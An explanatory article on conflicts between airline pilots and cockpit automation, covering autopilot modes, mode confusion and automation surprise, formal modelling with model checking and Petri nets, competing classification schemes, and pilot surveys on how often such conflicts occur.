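# Conflicts between pilots and cockpit automation, and how they are modelled formally

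## What a conflict between pilot and automation is

Pilots of modern airliners share control of the aircraft with automatic systems, which steer it, set its engine thrust and follow its planned route for most of a flight. The pilot and the automation usually work towards the same end, but sometimes the automation levels the aircraft off when the pilot means to climb, or keeps climbing when the pilot means to level off. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this a conflict between pilot and automation. Computer scientists began studying these conflicts in the 1990s, because the automation follows fixed rules and a computer can search a description of those rules for problems before any aircraft flies with them.

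The Sperry Corporation developed the first autopilot in 1912, and it could keep an aircraft straight and level on a set heading, according to *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). Today's systems can fly nearly a whole trip, but problems between them and their crews have contributed to accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000) reports on a task force that studied 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. Poor interaction between the crew and the automatic systems was one of several causal factors in 20 percent of them.

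### The equipment

The autopilot controls pitch (nose up or down), roll and usually yaw by moving the aircraft's control surfaces in place of the pilot. The autothrottle, or autothrust, controls engine thrust. The flight management system is a computer that stores the route and sends the other two the commands they need to follow it.

The autopilot and autothrottle divide the work of controlling a climbing aircraft's speed and path. The autothrottle sets the thrust, and the autopilot moves the elevator, the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The Flight Safety Foundation describes two ways of pairing them. In one, the autothrottle keeps the thrust fixed while the autopilot holds the airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, and the rate of climb varies as a result. In the other, the autothrottle controls the airspeed while the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb or altitude.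 The two climbs can look identical to the pilot until the wind changes.

Settings like these are modes. A mode determines how the automation behaves. The pilot chooses one by pressing a button on the mode control panel, which some makers call the flight control unit. The pilot uses this strip of knobs and buttons to manage the next few minutes of flight, including the target altitude, speed and heading, and types a route into the flight management system for the longer term.

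A mode can be active or armed. An active mode is controlling the aircraft now. A mode is armed when the intent to change to it exists but the criteria for the change have not been met, according to *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance to aircraft makers. Suppose a pilot at 3,000 feet sets a target of 8,000 feet and selects a climb of 1,000 feet per minute. The climb mode is active, and altitude capture is armed. The automation then changes mode twice without further input from the pilot. Just short of 8,000 feet, altitude capture becomes active and starts to level the aircraft off, and at 8,000 feet altitude hold replaces it.

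The flight mode annunciator is the display that names the active and armed modes. On the displays in Garmin's *Flight Director Modes*, armed modes appear in white and active ones in green. When an armed mode takes over, its name moves to the active field and appears in inverse colours for ten seconds. US law (*14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*) requires an aircraft to indicate the current mode, any armed modes, and the transitions and reversions between them. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, because it shows what the pilot last chose, which may no longer be what the automation is doing.

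The FAA notes from service experience that an annunciation alone may be too unclear or too easy to overlook when the workload is high. Its later advice to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that pilots check the annunciator after every selection on the panel and again after any distraction.

A pilot who reads every annunciation can still lack information needed to predict what the autopilot will do. *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods* (Rushby, 2001) gives an example from the autopilot of a widely used airliner. Suppose the aircraft is climbing towards 27,000 feet and enters its capture mode at 25,000. As it passes 26,000 feet, the pilot turns the altitude dial to a new value. If the new value is 26,500 feet, the aircraft climbs to it and levels off. If it is 25,500 feet, the aircraft descends to it and levels off. If it is 24,500 feet, the aircraft climbs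 without limit. The autopilot compares the new value with the altitude at which capture began, here 25,000 feet, which no cockpit display shows. A crew encountered this behaviour in 1989. They were passing 26,500 feet when a controller cleared them down to 24,000, and the first officer dialled in the new altitude. The aircraft kept climbing, so gently that neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet.

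### The autopilot as a second agent

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, in *What the heck is it doing?* (2012), treat the pilot and the autopilot as two agents acting on one physical system, because an autopilot can make some mode changes without the pilot's prior consent, and sometimes despite the pilot's actions. To be an agent in this sense, an autopilot only has to be able to act on the aircraft by its own rules. It doesn't need wishes or beliefs.

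*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014), a later paper by the same researchers, adds that the two agents have different "sensors", "logics" and knowledge, and that each can take the guidance of the flight away from the other. The autopilot measures speed and altitude continuously, but has no access to a controller's voice on the radio or the sight of another aircraft through the window. The pilot has both, but checks the airspeed only from time to time. The pilot also weighs one consideration against another, while the autopilot applies a rule, such as levelling off whenever the speed gets too low.

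The pilot and the automation can each intervene against the other. The automation can make what the FAA calls a mode reversion, an automatic change back to an earlier or default mode, which the crew has not requested and "therefore may be unexpected". The pilot can override an autopilot that is still engaged by pushing or pulling the controls. The FAA advises that an autopilot should disengage under a significant force of this kind, and gives 25 pounds at the control column as the threshold on some aircraft types. Below the threshold, the pilot and the autopilot both act on the same controls.

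This view of the cockpit goes back at least to Sarter and Woods (1993). In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, they present crews and "agent-like machines" as parts of one joint system that share the mental work, and argue for studying the two together. This does not imply that they share the responsibility. Under the FAA's advice to airlines, the pilot flying is always controlling the aircraft, whether the automation is on or off. The two-agent description covers who can move the aircraft, but who should prevail when the two disagree is a separate question of authority.

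### Conflict, surprise, confusion and failure

Pizziol and colleagues define a conflict between two agents as the execution of incoherent actions, where one action tends to take the system to a state Sa and another tends to take it to a different state Sb. The incoherence or its consequences must also matter for the mission, for safety or for something else important.

The 1989 climb fits this definition. The first officer's action tended to take the aircraft to 24,000 feet, while the autopilot's tended to keep it climbing without limit. The difference mattered because a controller might have assigned the airspace above that altitude to another aircraft.

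Each agent's actions may be perfectly sensible taken alone. In one of the examples that Pizziol and colleagues give, two agents both want to reach 5,000 feet, but one estimates the present altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000. The first therefore descends and the second climbs. They have the same goal and no quarrel about it, and they are in conflict all the same. (Disagreement over facts is one of several sources of conflict, and gives its name to one class of them.)

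The requirement that the conflict matter is the loosest part of the definition, but it would be hard to do without. Whenever a pilot turns a knob, the automation briefly keeps steering for the old value, and nobody would want to count that as a conflict. Deciding which conflicts matter takes a judgement that the formula Sa ≠ Sb does not contain. An aircraft that strays 400 feet from its altitude may trouble no one in an empty sky, but the same deviation is dangerous just below another aircraft. In their simulator experiment, Pizziol and colleagues based this judgement largely on a figure from air traffic practice, a vertical separation of 500 feet.

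The definition leaves out what the pilot thinks, which distinguishes conflict from automation surprise and mode confusion. Both of these depend on the pilot's mental model, the idea of how the automation works that the pilot uses to predict what it will do. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) defines an automation surprise as a departure of the system's actual behaviour from what the operator's mental model predicts. Mode confusion arises when the system is in a different mode from the one the operator assumes. A mental model can leave out a great deal without causing either, and a good one leaves out whatever the pilot doesn't need to know. A surprise does not always mean that the pilot was poorly trained. In the 1989 climb, the display did not show the number that determined what the autopilot would do, so no pilot could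 have formed an accurate model from it, and Rushby attributes the fault to the design.

A conflict also differs from an equipment failure, which the FAA defines as an occurrence after which a component can no longer function as intended. In the 1989 climb, every component worked as its designers intended.

Four invented cases show that each of these can occur without the other three.

A pilot and an autopilot can be in a dangerous conflict even when nothing has failed and the pilot is neither surprised by the autopilot nor confused about its mode. Suppose the autopilot is holding 8,000 feet, and the pilot knows it. A glider appears ahead, and the pilot pulls back on the column without disconnecting the autopilot. The autopilot pushes the nose down again towards 8,000 feet, as the pilot expected.

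In another example, a pilot selects a climb at constant airspeed and correctly reads the mode on the annunciator. The aircraft flies into a changing wind, and the rate of climb drops by half as the autopilot maintains the airspeed. The pilot had not expected this and is startled. The aircraft is still climbing to the altitude the pilot wants, so this is a surprise but not a conflict.

Mode confusion can occur on its own. For example, a pilot may believe that the autopilot is holding a climb of 1,000 feet per minute when it is actually holding an airspeed that happens to give that climb rate on that day and at that weight. The aircraft levels off where it should, so the pilot has no reason to notice the mistake until a flight on which holding the airspeed gives a different climb rate.

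Finally, an aircraft has two autopilots, and the idle one fails in cruise. A message appears, the crew notes it, and the engaged autopilot keeps flying the aircraft.

In practice the four overlap, and pilots cannot always tell them apart. Pizziol and colleagues put ten general aviation pilots in a simulator with an autopilot that made certain mode changes automatically. In one situation, the pilots had orders to level off below oncoming traffic, but the autopilot began to climb because the speed was close to its limit. Eight of the nine pilots who met this situation climbed past their assigned altitude. They said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the climb, so there was a conflict but no surprise. In another situation, the aircraft levelled off during a descent. Only one pilot reported understanding why. The others thought the autopilot had failed, though it was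 working as designed. Pilots' accounts are therefore weak evidence of which of the four has occurred, and an analyst needs a description of what the automation was doing and why.

### Descriptions that a computer can search

Such a description can be very small. For example, an autopilot might have two modes, Climb and Hold, and a button for each. It also has one automatic rule, which changes the mode from Climb to Hold if the airspeed gets too low, so that the aircraft can regain speed. The pilot doesn't know about this rule, so in the pilot's mental model only the buttons change the mode.

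This autopilot is a state machine, a set of states and the events that move the system between them. Its two states are Climb and Hold, and its three events are the CLIMB button, the HOLD button and "speed low", which can occur only in Climb. The pilot's mental model is also a state machine, with the same two states but only the two button events. Rushby's method is to run the two machines side by side and look for a point where their states differ. Each combined state is a pair, with the actual mode first and the mode in the pilot's mind second, so there are four conceivable pairs.

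An invariant is a property that must hold in every state the system can reach. The natural invariant here is that both members of the pair are the same. Model checking tests it by exhaustive search. The program begins in the starting state, tries every event, records each new state, and repeats this from each new state until it finds one that breaks the invariant or runs out of new states. The whole search from (Hold, Hold), which satisfies the invariant, takes six steps.

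| Step | From | Event | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Hold, Hold) | CLIMB button | (Climb, Climb) | New state, invariant holds |
| 2 | (Hold, Hold) | HOLD button | (Hold, Hold) | Already seen |
| 3 | (Hold, Hold) | Speed low | none | Event cannot occur in Hold |
| 4 | (Climb, Climb) | CLIMB button | (Climb, Climb) | Already seen |
| 5 | (Climb, Climb) | HOLD button | (Hold, Hold) | Already seen |
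| 6 | (Climb, Climb) | Speed low | (Hold, Climb) | New state, invariant broken |

The program stops and prints an error trace, which lists the events that led to the bad state: CLIMB button, then speed low. The trace is useful because a designer can read it as a story in which the pilot starts a climb, the speed decays, the autopilot levels off, and the pilot still thinks the aircraft is climbing.

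Suppose the designer now adds a chime to the automatic change, and the pilot knows what the chime means. In the model, "speed low" then moves both members of the pair to Hold. A second search goes through the same six steps, except that the last one leads back to (Hold, Hold). No new states remain, and the invariant holds in both states the system can reach, which proves that it always holds in this model. The proof assumes that the pilot always hears the chime, which the FAA's remarks on busy cockpits give reason to doubt.

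Real autopilots have far more states, and quantities such as altitude take so many values that no program could try them all. Rushby therefore simplifies the model. To study mode changes near a target altitude, a model only needs to record whether the aircraft is near it, at it, or neither. A simplified model may allow physically impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before getting near it. This is safe when checking invariants, because if the model includes every behaviour of the real system and none of the model's behaviours breaks the invariant, the real system cannot break it either. The impossible sequences can cause an occasional false alarm, which an analyst has to recognise and remove by adding detail to the model.

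The usual alternative is to put test pilots in a simulator. A test pilot resembles an airline pilot far more closely than a two-state mental model does, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. According to Rushby, complete searches of simplified models of computer hardware and communication protocols have generally found more problems than partial tests of the real systems. He proposes such searches as an addition to experiments with people, and concedes that they do not cover matters such as an overloaded pilot's attention.

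Petri nets are the other formal tool needed for the cases. A state machine is in one state at a time, which is awkward when several agents act in parallel and only sometimes synchronise. A Petri net instead represents the state by tokens held in places, which are drawn as circles. Transitions, drawn as bars, move the tokens. Pizziol and colleagues write a net as ⟨P, T, F, B⟩, where P is a finite set of places and T a finite set of transitions. F and B, the forward and backward incidence functions, record the arrows of the drawing by assigning a whole number to every pair of a place and a transition. Here, B(p, t) is the number of tokens that transition t takes from place p, and F(p, t) is the number it puts there, though textbooks differ over which of the two to call forward.

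The distribution of tokens at a given moment is the marking, M. A transition t may fire when every place p holds enough tokens, M(p) ≥ B(p, t), and the event attached to the transition occurs. The new marking is then

M′(p) = M(p) − B(p, t) + F(p, t).

The first version of the invented autopilot, without the chime, needs four places: two for the actual mode and two for the mode the pilot thinks it is in. One token stands for the autopilot and one for the pilot. Both tokens start in Hold. The transition for pressing CLIMB takes one token from each Hold place. Each place has one, so the transition fires when the pilot presses CLIMB.

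| Place | Tokens before | Taken (B) | Added (F) | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot in Hold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Autopilot in Climb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pilot thinks Hold | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot thinks Climb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two tokens have moved together, because the pilot caused the change and knows about it. "Speed low" moves a token from "Autopilot in Climb" to "Autopilot in Hold" but leaves the pilot's token where it was. After it fires, the CLIMB transition lacks a token in "Pilot thinks Hold", while the HOLD transition and "speed low" both lack one in "Autopilot in Climb". Nothing in the net can fire again, and Pizziol and colleagues recognise a conflict by such dead transitions. The buttons in the cockpit still work, but the net describes a pilot who presses CLIMB only when the aircraft is in Hold and the pilot knows it. Here the pilot doesn't know it, so the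 orderly exchange with the autopilot ends.

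## How conflicts have been classified

Researchers have sorted conflicts between pilots and automation in three main ways. Software engineers sort them by the design feature that makes them likely, such as a mode that changes without a command. Researchers who study software agents sort them by what the pilot and the automation disagree about. More recently, human factors researchers have sorted them by what went wrong in the system, such as a broken sensor or a display that hides what the autopilot is doing. The same event can be classified in all three ways, and the classifications often imply different repairs.

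### By design feature

In 1997 Leveson, Sandys and colleagues listed six design features that can lead to mode confusion. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues use the same list in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, a later paper from Leveson's group.

| Feature | What the pilot meets |
|---|---|
| Indirect mode change | The automation changes mode without an explicit command |
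| Operator authority limit | A command has no effect |
| Unintended side effect | One command changes more than the pilot meant to change |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar tasks call for different actions |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The displays do not show what the automation is doing |
| Ambiguous interface | An entry or a display can mean two things |

Several of these appear in the accidents and incidents that Gawron (2019) collected in *Automation in Aviation* for the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. In September 1994 an Airbus A310 approaching Paris-Orly exceeded the maximum speed for its flap setting. This triggered an indirect mode change, and the autothrottle added power while the crew were trying to descend. The aircraft stalled, but the crew recovered it. In 1972 the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 near Miami were busy with a landing gear problem when a light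 force on the control wheel disengaged altitude hold, a side effect as defined in the list. They did not hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft crashed.

The Airbus A320 has an ambiguous interface, in which one knob sets either a descent angle or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. In 1990 a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and caught the error only after the aircraft had gone well below its minimum altitude. In 1992 an A320 crashed near Strasbourg, and the evidence suggests that its crew had made the same kind of mistake, setting 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees.

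Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to find such features before an aircraft flies. They wrote one model of the steps a pilot takes during a descent and another of how the pilot expects the automation to behave, then searched the two models together for the six features. They based their flight management system on the MD-11 airliner's, but invented many of the details.

Rodriguez and colleagues found an indirect mode change in how the system handles excessive speed. Suppose there is a limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet. If the descending aircraft is still flying faster than that at 10,750 feet, the system shows a message about the speed limit, makes 10,000 feet the new target altitude and stops the descent. Its mode has changed from Descent Path to Descent Path Overspeed. Once the speed drops to 247 knots, the system clears the message and resumes the descent. The flight mode annunciator shows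 the same thing throughout, so the pilot sees the message come and go but cannot tell that the mode has changed. The researchers suggest adding alerts for the stop and the restart, which would make the indirect change less likely to confuse pilots but would not remove it.

The same system also behaves inconsistently. When the aircraft is more than five knots too fast on its descent path, the display shows "ADD DRAG", and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes. When it is more than five knots too slow, the display shows "REDUCE DRAG", but the pilot does not have to do anything, because the system automatically adds thrust at ten knots below the target. Because the messages look like counterparts, a pilot who has learned to ignore "REDUCE DRAG" could easily ignore "ADD DRAG" too.

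Feary later proposed a shorter set of terms: automated, armed and inhibited behaviour. Pizziol and colleagues combine these with the 1997 list to make three groups. The first contains indirect mode changes, automated behaviour and armed behaviour, because in all of them the autopilot changes state without any simultaneous action by the pilot. The second contains operator authority limits, which Feary calls inhibited behaviour. The third contains unintended side effects, as when a change to the lateral guidance also alters the vertical guidance.

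Poor feedback is not a separate group in this arrangement. Pizziol and colleagues treat it as something that makes the other features dangerous, which seems right. Altitude capture, for example, is an indirect mode change that occurs on nearly every flight, but it rarely troubles a pilot who expects it and can see it on the annunciator.

The design-feature lists therefore classify vulnerabilities, which an aircraft can have for years without an accident. Engineers can look for these vulnerabilities in a specification, and computer scientists have since turned some of them into properties that a program can check. But engineers cannot tell from a specification which vulnerabilities will confuse a real crew, and Rodriguez and colleagues leave that judgement to human factors experts.

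### By what the agents disagree about

The second scheme divides the conflicts themselves into logical, physical and knowledge conflicts. Pizziol and colleagues take it from work on multi-agent systems by Tessier and others (2000).

In a logical conflict, the agents have contradictory goals. For example, two agents control the altitude of an aircraft at 4,000 feet, and one tries to climb to 6,000 feet while the other tries to descend to 2,000. To resolve the conflict, one agent has to give way or the two have to find a trade-off. Better information would not help, because both already have the facts.

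An Air France Boeing 747 had what looks like a logical conflict at Tahiti in September 1993, according to Gawron's account. The crew were flying the approach by hand with the autothrottle engaged. At the point where the published procedure has an aircraft climb away if it cannot land, the automation commanded a climb and the autothrottle added power. The crew meant to land, so they pulled the thrust levers back to idle and held them there. Two seconds before touchdown, one lever moved forward to nearly full thrust and stayed there. The aircraft landed long and fast and ran off the side of the runway.

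In a physical conflict, the agents' goals are independent, but there aren't enough resources to achieve both. In an example from Pizziol and colleagues, one agent needs thrust to climb at a certain rate, another needs it to turn at a certain rate, and the engines cannot supply enough for both. The remedy is a better way of sharing the thrust.

In a knowledge conflict, the agents' goals are compatible but their information differs, as with the two agents who were both making for 5,000 feet. Pizziol and colleagues also call these conflicts epistemic, and include automation surprises among them. They describe a real case from July 2011, when the French research agency Onera was testing an unmanned helicopter. The helicopter was flying itself towards a first waypoint when rain began, and a safety pilot took over by remote control. While bringing it in to land, the pilot happened to fly it over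 that waypoint. The software recorded the waypoint as reached and moved on to the next phase of the plan. When the rain stopped and the pilot handed control back, the helicopter set off for the second waypoint. The team had expected it to go to the first, and began to panic. None of the dozen or so people working on the test besides the pilots worked out what the helicopter was doing, and they took it for a failure.

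The helicopter and its operators were following the same plan, so changing the plan would not have prevented the conflict. Someone needed to tell the operators that the software had moved to a later step. The classification is useful because it separates conflicts like this one, which information could have prevented, from conflicts like the one at Tahiti, where the crew already knew that the engines were adding power.

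It is harder to apply when the automation's goal is open to interpretation. A pilot can say what the goal was, but an analyst has to read an autopilot's goal from its settings, and these can point in different directions. The altitude window may show 6,000 feet while the active mode holds 8,000. The scheme also leaves out who was entitled to decide, which is the subject of separate work on authority conflicts, and the stage at which the disagreement arose. (Wen's scheme, which divides conflicts into those of observation, interpretation and action, covers the last of these.)

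### By failure mechanism

Psychologists run experiments on how people respond when automation fails, but they have not agreed on what counts as a failure. A narrow definition leaves out many of the events that occur in real cockpits, while a very broad one covers too much to explain anything. To address this problem, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, reviewed three aviation safety events that do not fit the narrow definition and proposed a taxonomy.

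Its first category is elementary automation failures, in which an isolated component fails. The second is systemic automation failures, which arise from how equipment, logic and functions interact. The third is breakdowns in the interaction between people and automation. A separate category covers slips and misconceptions by operators and organisations. Conflicts like the 1989 climb, in which no component failed, belong with the interaction breakdowns.

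Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) replied with their own scheme in *Framing Automation and Human Error*. They consider the original taxonomy to be based on the visible symptoms of design problems, and wanted one based on how people and automation interact. They start from Rasmussen's three levels of human behaviour. At the skill level, a person makes practised, continuous movements, such as keeping a car in its lane. At the rule level, the person recognises a familiar situation and carries out a stored response. At the knowledge level, the person works out what to do from an understanding of the situation and the goal.

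An autopilot holding an altitude is working at the skill level. When it changes mode because certain conditions are met, it is working at the rule level. Van Paassen and colleagues find no equivalent of the knowledge level in current automation, so the operators have to supply it. If a sensor indicates a stall throughout a normal take-off and climb, a person who knows how aircraft fly will conclude that the sensor is broken, but automation that checks only the sensor reading and a few switches will respond as though the aircraft were stalling.

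Van Paassen and colleagues sort failures into four classes. A basic failure is a breakdown in sensing, calculating or moving something, and resembles a human slip at the skill level. In a design-induced failure, the automation follows its rules correctly in a situation that the designers did not foresee. For example, when a Boeing 737 MAX lost a door plug in January 2024, a device opened the flight deck door because the cabin had lost pressure, and the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. Coordination failures occur when people cannot observe, understand or control what the automation is doing, and they discuss autopilot mode confusion under this heading. Systemic failures come from several systems acting at once, and their example is the Turkish Airlines accident near Amsterdam in 2009. The autothrottle wrongly went into the mode for the last moments before touchdown and reduced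 power while the autopilot kept the aircraft on its vertical path, and the aircraft stalled.

The Turkish Airlines accident also shows a limit of the two-agent view. If the autopilot and autothrottle count as one agent, the view cannot describe the conflict between them. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that every automated function should count as an additional agent on the flight deck.

Only the first two of their classes follow from Rasmussen's levels. Coordination and systemic failures are sensible categories, but they don't depend on the idea of skills or rules. The classes also overlap. On a Qantas flight in 2008, a computer briefly sent some data with the wrong label, and a design fault in the checking software let the data through. Van Paassen and colleagues describe this as a basic error combined with a failure of design.

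*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) objects to the emphasis on failure. According to the paper, the main job of human factors is to specify how cockpit displays convey the automation's state and behaviour, whether it has failed or is working as designed. For these conflicts, that would make feedback the central issue rather than one of six, as in the 1997 list. This view is less useful in a case like Tahiti, where the crew could feel the levers pushing against their hands.

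### One event under the three schemes

An invented example illustrates the differences. An airliner is descending to 6,000 feet when a controller assigns a new heading. The pilot presses the heading button as the aircraft passes 8,000 feet. On this aircraft, the button also changes the vertical mode to altitude hold, so the aircraft levels off at 8,000 feet, where another aircraft is approaching. The annunciator shows the mode change, but the pilot is watching the heading and misses it.

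In a second version, the pilot notices the change at once and selects a descent. The autopilot ignores the command, because one of its rules keeps it in altitude hold for at least thirty seconds.

In a third version, the heading button works as the pilot expects, but a faulty altimeter gives the autopilot a reading of 6,000 feet when the aircraft is at 8,000. The pilot's altimeter is correct.

| Version | Design feature | Disagreement | Skraaning and Jamieson | Van Paassen and colleagues |
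|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading button changes the vertical mode | Unintended side effect | Knowledge | Interaction breakdown | Coordination failure |
| Autopilot ignores the command | Operator authority limit | Logical | Interaction breakdown | Coordination failure |
| Altimeter misleads the autopilot | None | Knowledge | Systemic failure | Basic failure |

The design-feature list and the scheme based on disagreement both separate the first two versions. Both failure taxonomies put them in a single category, although the first needs a better button or display and the second needs a different rule. The failure taxonomies classify the faulty altimeter better. The 1997 list has no entry for it, and the knowledge class groups it with the heading button, although a mechanic could fix the altimeter but not the problem with the button.

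Some of the entries in the table are debatable. Rodriguez and colleagues define an indirect mode change as one made without an explicit command. The pilot never commanded a change of vertical mode, so the first version is an indirect mode change by their definition, as well as a side effect. It isn't an indirect mode change by the definition in the 2014 paper by Pizziol and colleagues, because the pilot was pressing a button at the time. The first version could also count as a design-induced failure, since the designers presumably did not picture a pilot changing heading during a descent. The two failure taxonomies differ over the altimeter because van Paassen and colleagues count sensors as part of the automation, reasoning that a pilot who loses the automation's support will see a failure of the automation, whichever component caused it.

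None of the schemes records how long the pilot took to notice the conflict or how close the other aircraft came, so two events with the same labels can differ greatly in how dangerous they were.

### Later revisions

Leveson's group has since moved from listing features to analysing hazards. In *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*, Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) adapt a general hazard analysis method to systems that people and automation control together. They trace mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, which lead operators to take inappropriate control actions.

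*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Dutch government, sorts mode confusion in partly automated cars by three causes. (SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, is a standard for dangers that arise when a system works as designed.) A driver may misperceive what the car is doing, for example by thinking that adaptive cruise control is slowing for traffic when the car is slowing on a hill. A driver may also have wrong beliefs about what the system can do, or may fail to see what its limits mean for safety. All three causes concern the driver's understanding, so the scheme subdivides knowledge conflicts and does not cover logical or physical ones. Van der Ploeg and colleagues add that the causes often interact and that no single method fully measures mode confusion.

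In *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) argue that the nature of a conflict between a person and an AI system depends on how the person thinks of the system. Someone who regards it as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement as a technical matter, to be settled by examining the data and the method, while someone who regards it as a teammate may take the disagreement personally and see the system as unsupportive or as stepping outside its role. Matthews and colleagues borrow this distinction from research on human teams, which separates conflict over a task from conflict over a relationship. They suggest that conflict over a relationship needs dialogue and a different sort of trust before the two sides can compromise.

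The theory is about systems that can explain and defend their judgements, which an ordinary autopilot cannot do. The pilot can only accept what it does, reprogram it or disconnect it. Matthews and colleagues note that operators of traditional automation commonly deal with conflict by neglecting the system and relying on their own judgement, which is harmful when the system was right. They call the theory preliminary because there is little evidence about humanlike conflicts with machines. But pilots sometimes speak of automation as they would of a colleague. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, report remarks such as "Stop interrupting me while I am busy", and quote a definition of a software agent as a program so obscure that its user must think of it as a "quirky, but powerful, person".

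### The dispute over surprise

Researchers agree that a surprised pilot expected something else. They disagree about why, and about whether the pilot did anything wrong.

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of the problem to the pilot's attention. In their model, a pilot whose automation keeps working comes to trust it too much, checks it less, and eventually loses track of the situation. This implies that there is a right amount of checking and that the pilot does too little. The remedy is to make people more resistant to complacency.

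Rankin, Woltjer and Field describe surprise as part of ordinary sense-making. People interpret what they see in terms of what they already believe is happening, and they can overlook signs that don't fit until the mismatch becomes too large and they have to revise the belief. A pilot who does this with ambiguous displays and conflicting demands is reasoning normally. Training should include ambiguous situations so crews can practise revising their beliefs.

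Woods and Sarter similarly describe surprises as breakdowns in coordination between crews and machines. In their studies, the risk was greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot's mental model had gaps, and the feedback was weak. They also found that crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through its target altitude, and seldom from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover.

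de Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, tried to decide between the complacency model and the sense-making model with a survey. They used a questionnaire of 20 questions, distributed through the Dutch airline pilots' association, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. They received 200 replies, from pilots with a median of 7,500 flying hours. The questionnaire asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 pilots described such an event. De Boer and Dekker derived three pairs of predictions from the two models and compared them with the answers.

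| Question | Complacency model | Sense-making model | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the system fall? | Considerably | Not necessarily | 59 percent reported no change, and 9 percent a drop in the upper half of the scale |
| Who discovered the surprise? | An alerting system or the other pilot | The pilot | 89 percent the pilot, 7 percent an alerting system, 5 percent the other pilot |
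| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation in context | System malfunction in 63 percent of events |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the data fit the sense-making model on all three points. The result on trust is the most persuasive. Only 17 of the 180 pilots reported a large drop in trust, fewer than would be expected if a single surprise did considerable damage to it.

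The other two results are weaker. The questionnaire covered occasions when pilots had wondered aloud what the automation was doing, which favours surprises they noticed themselves. It could not detect surprises that nobody noticed, like the climb past the assigned altitude in the simulator experiment by Pizziol and colleagues. The complacency model does not explicitly include the prediction that an alert or a colleague will discover the problem. De Boer and Dekker inferred this from its claim that complacency grows until something contradicts it.

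The cause pilots gave most often was a system malfunction, which neither model predicts. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret this answer as a lack of understanding, because aircraft systems are highly reliable. They may well be right, since most pilots in the simulator experiment also mistook normal behaviour for a failure. But the main evidence on this point then depends on reinterpreting what the pilots reported.

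The percentages that De Boer and Dekker report for the remaining causes are not all directly comparable with the 63 percent for malfunctions, which is a share of the 180 events. Too much trust made up 12 percent of the 315 reasons that pilots gave, and poor awareness of the situation made up 8 percent. As shares of events, these come to 21 and 14 percent. The figure for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems is 19 percent, and if that is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge. When asked about surprises in general, pilots rated lack of knowledge as a slightly more frequent cause, at 3.1 out of 6, than too much trust, at 2.9.

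Another study better supports the idea that the situation matters. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19 percent for one event to 86 percent for another. Some automation behaviour is much harder to understand, and carelessness cannot easily account for the gap, since the same group explained all five events.

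Pilots may be surprised even when their mental model is right. One pilot in the Dutch survey wrote that after an approach is reprogrammed, the aircraft can turn back towards the start of it. The pilot understood why, "but a fraction of a second you are still surprised". Rushby defines a surprise as a departure from what the mental model predicts. That definition covers this case only if the mental model is what the pilot has in mind at that moment, rather than everything the pilot knows. The difference matters in formal modelling because a program can compare the autopilot only with expectations that somebody has written down. Pizziol and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling what the pilot does, without assuming anything about a mental model.

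### How often conflicts occur

Surveys suggest that surprises are common and usually harmless. De Boer and Hurts analysed the same Dutch questionnaire in *Automation surprise* and estimated that each pilot has about three surprises a year. The median pilot in the sample made 28 flights a month, which works out to roughly one surprise per hundred flights. In 90 percent of the events the aircraft did not end up in an undesired state, and only one event led to damage. De Boer and Dekker estimate that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

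*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and De Andrade, 2022) reports a similar figure. The 145 pilots surveyed reported an average of two mode confusions a year, and less experienced pilots were more likely to have them. Both surveys rely on memory and leave out any confusion that the pilots never noticed.

Incident reports have the same gap. Gawron cites a 1996 review by an FAA team, which drew on accident and incident reports and on a confidential US database that pilots and controllers contribute to voluntarily. Incorrect settings appeared in 28 percent of the reports, improper use of systems in 15 percent, and lack of mode awareness in only 6 percent. The FAA team suspected that the last figure was low because people have difficulty reporting something they are not aware of. The categories also overlap, since a pilot who is confused about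 the mode is likely to enter a wrong setting.

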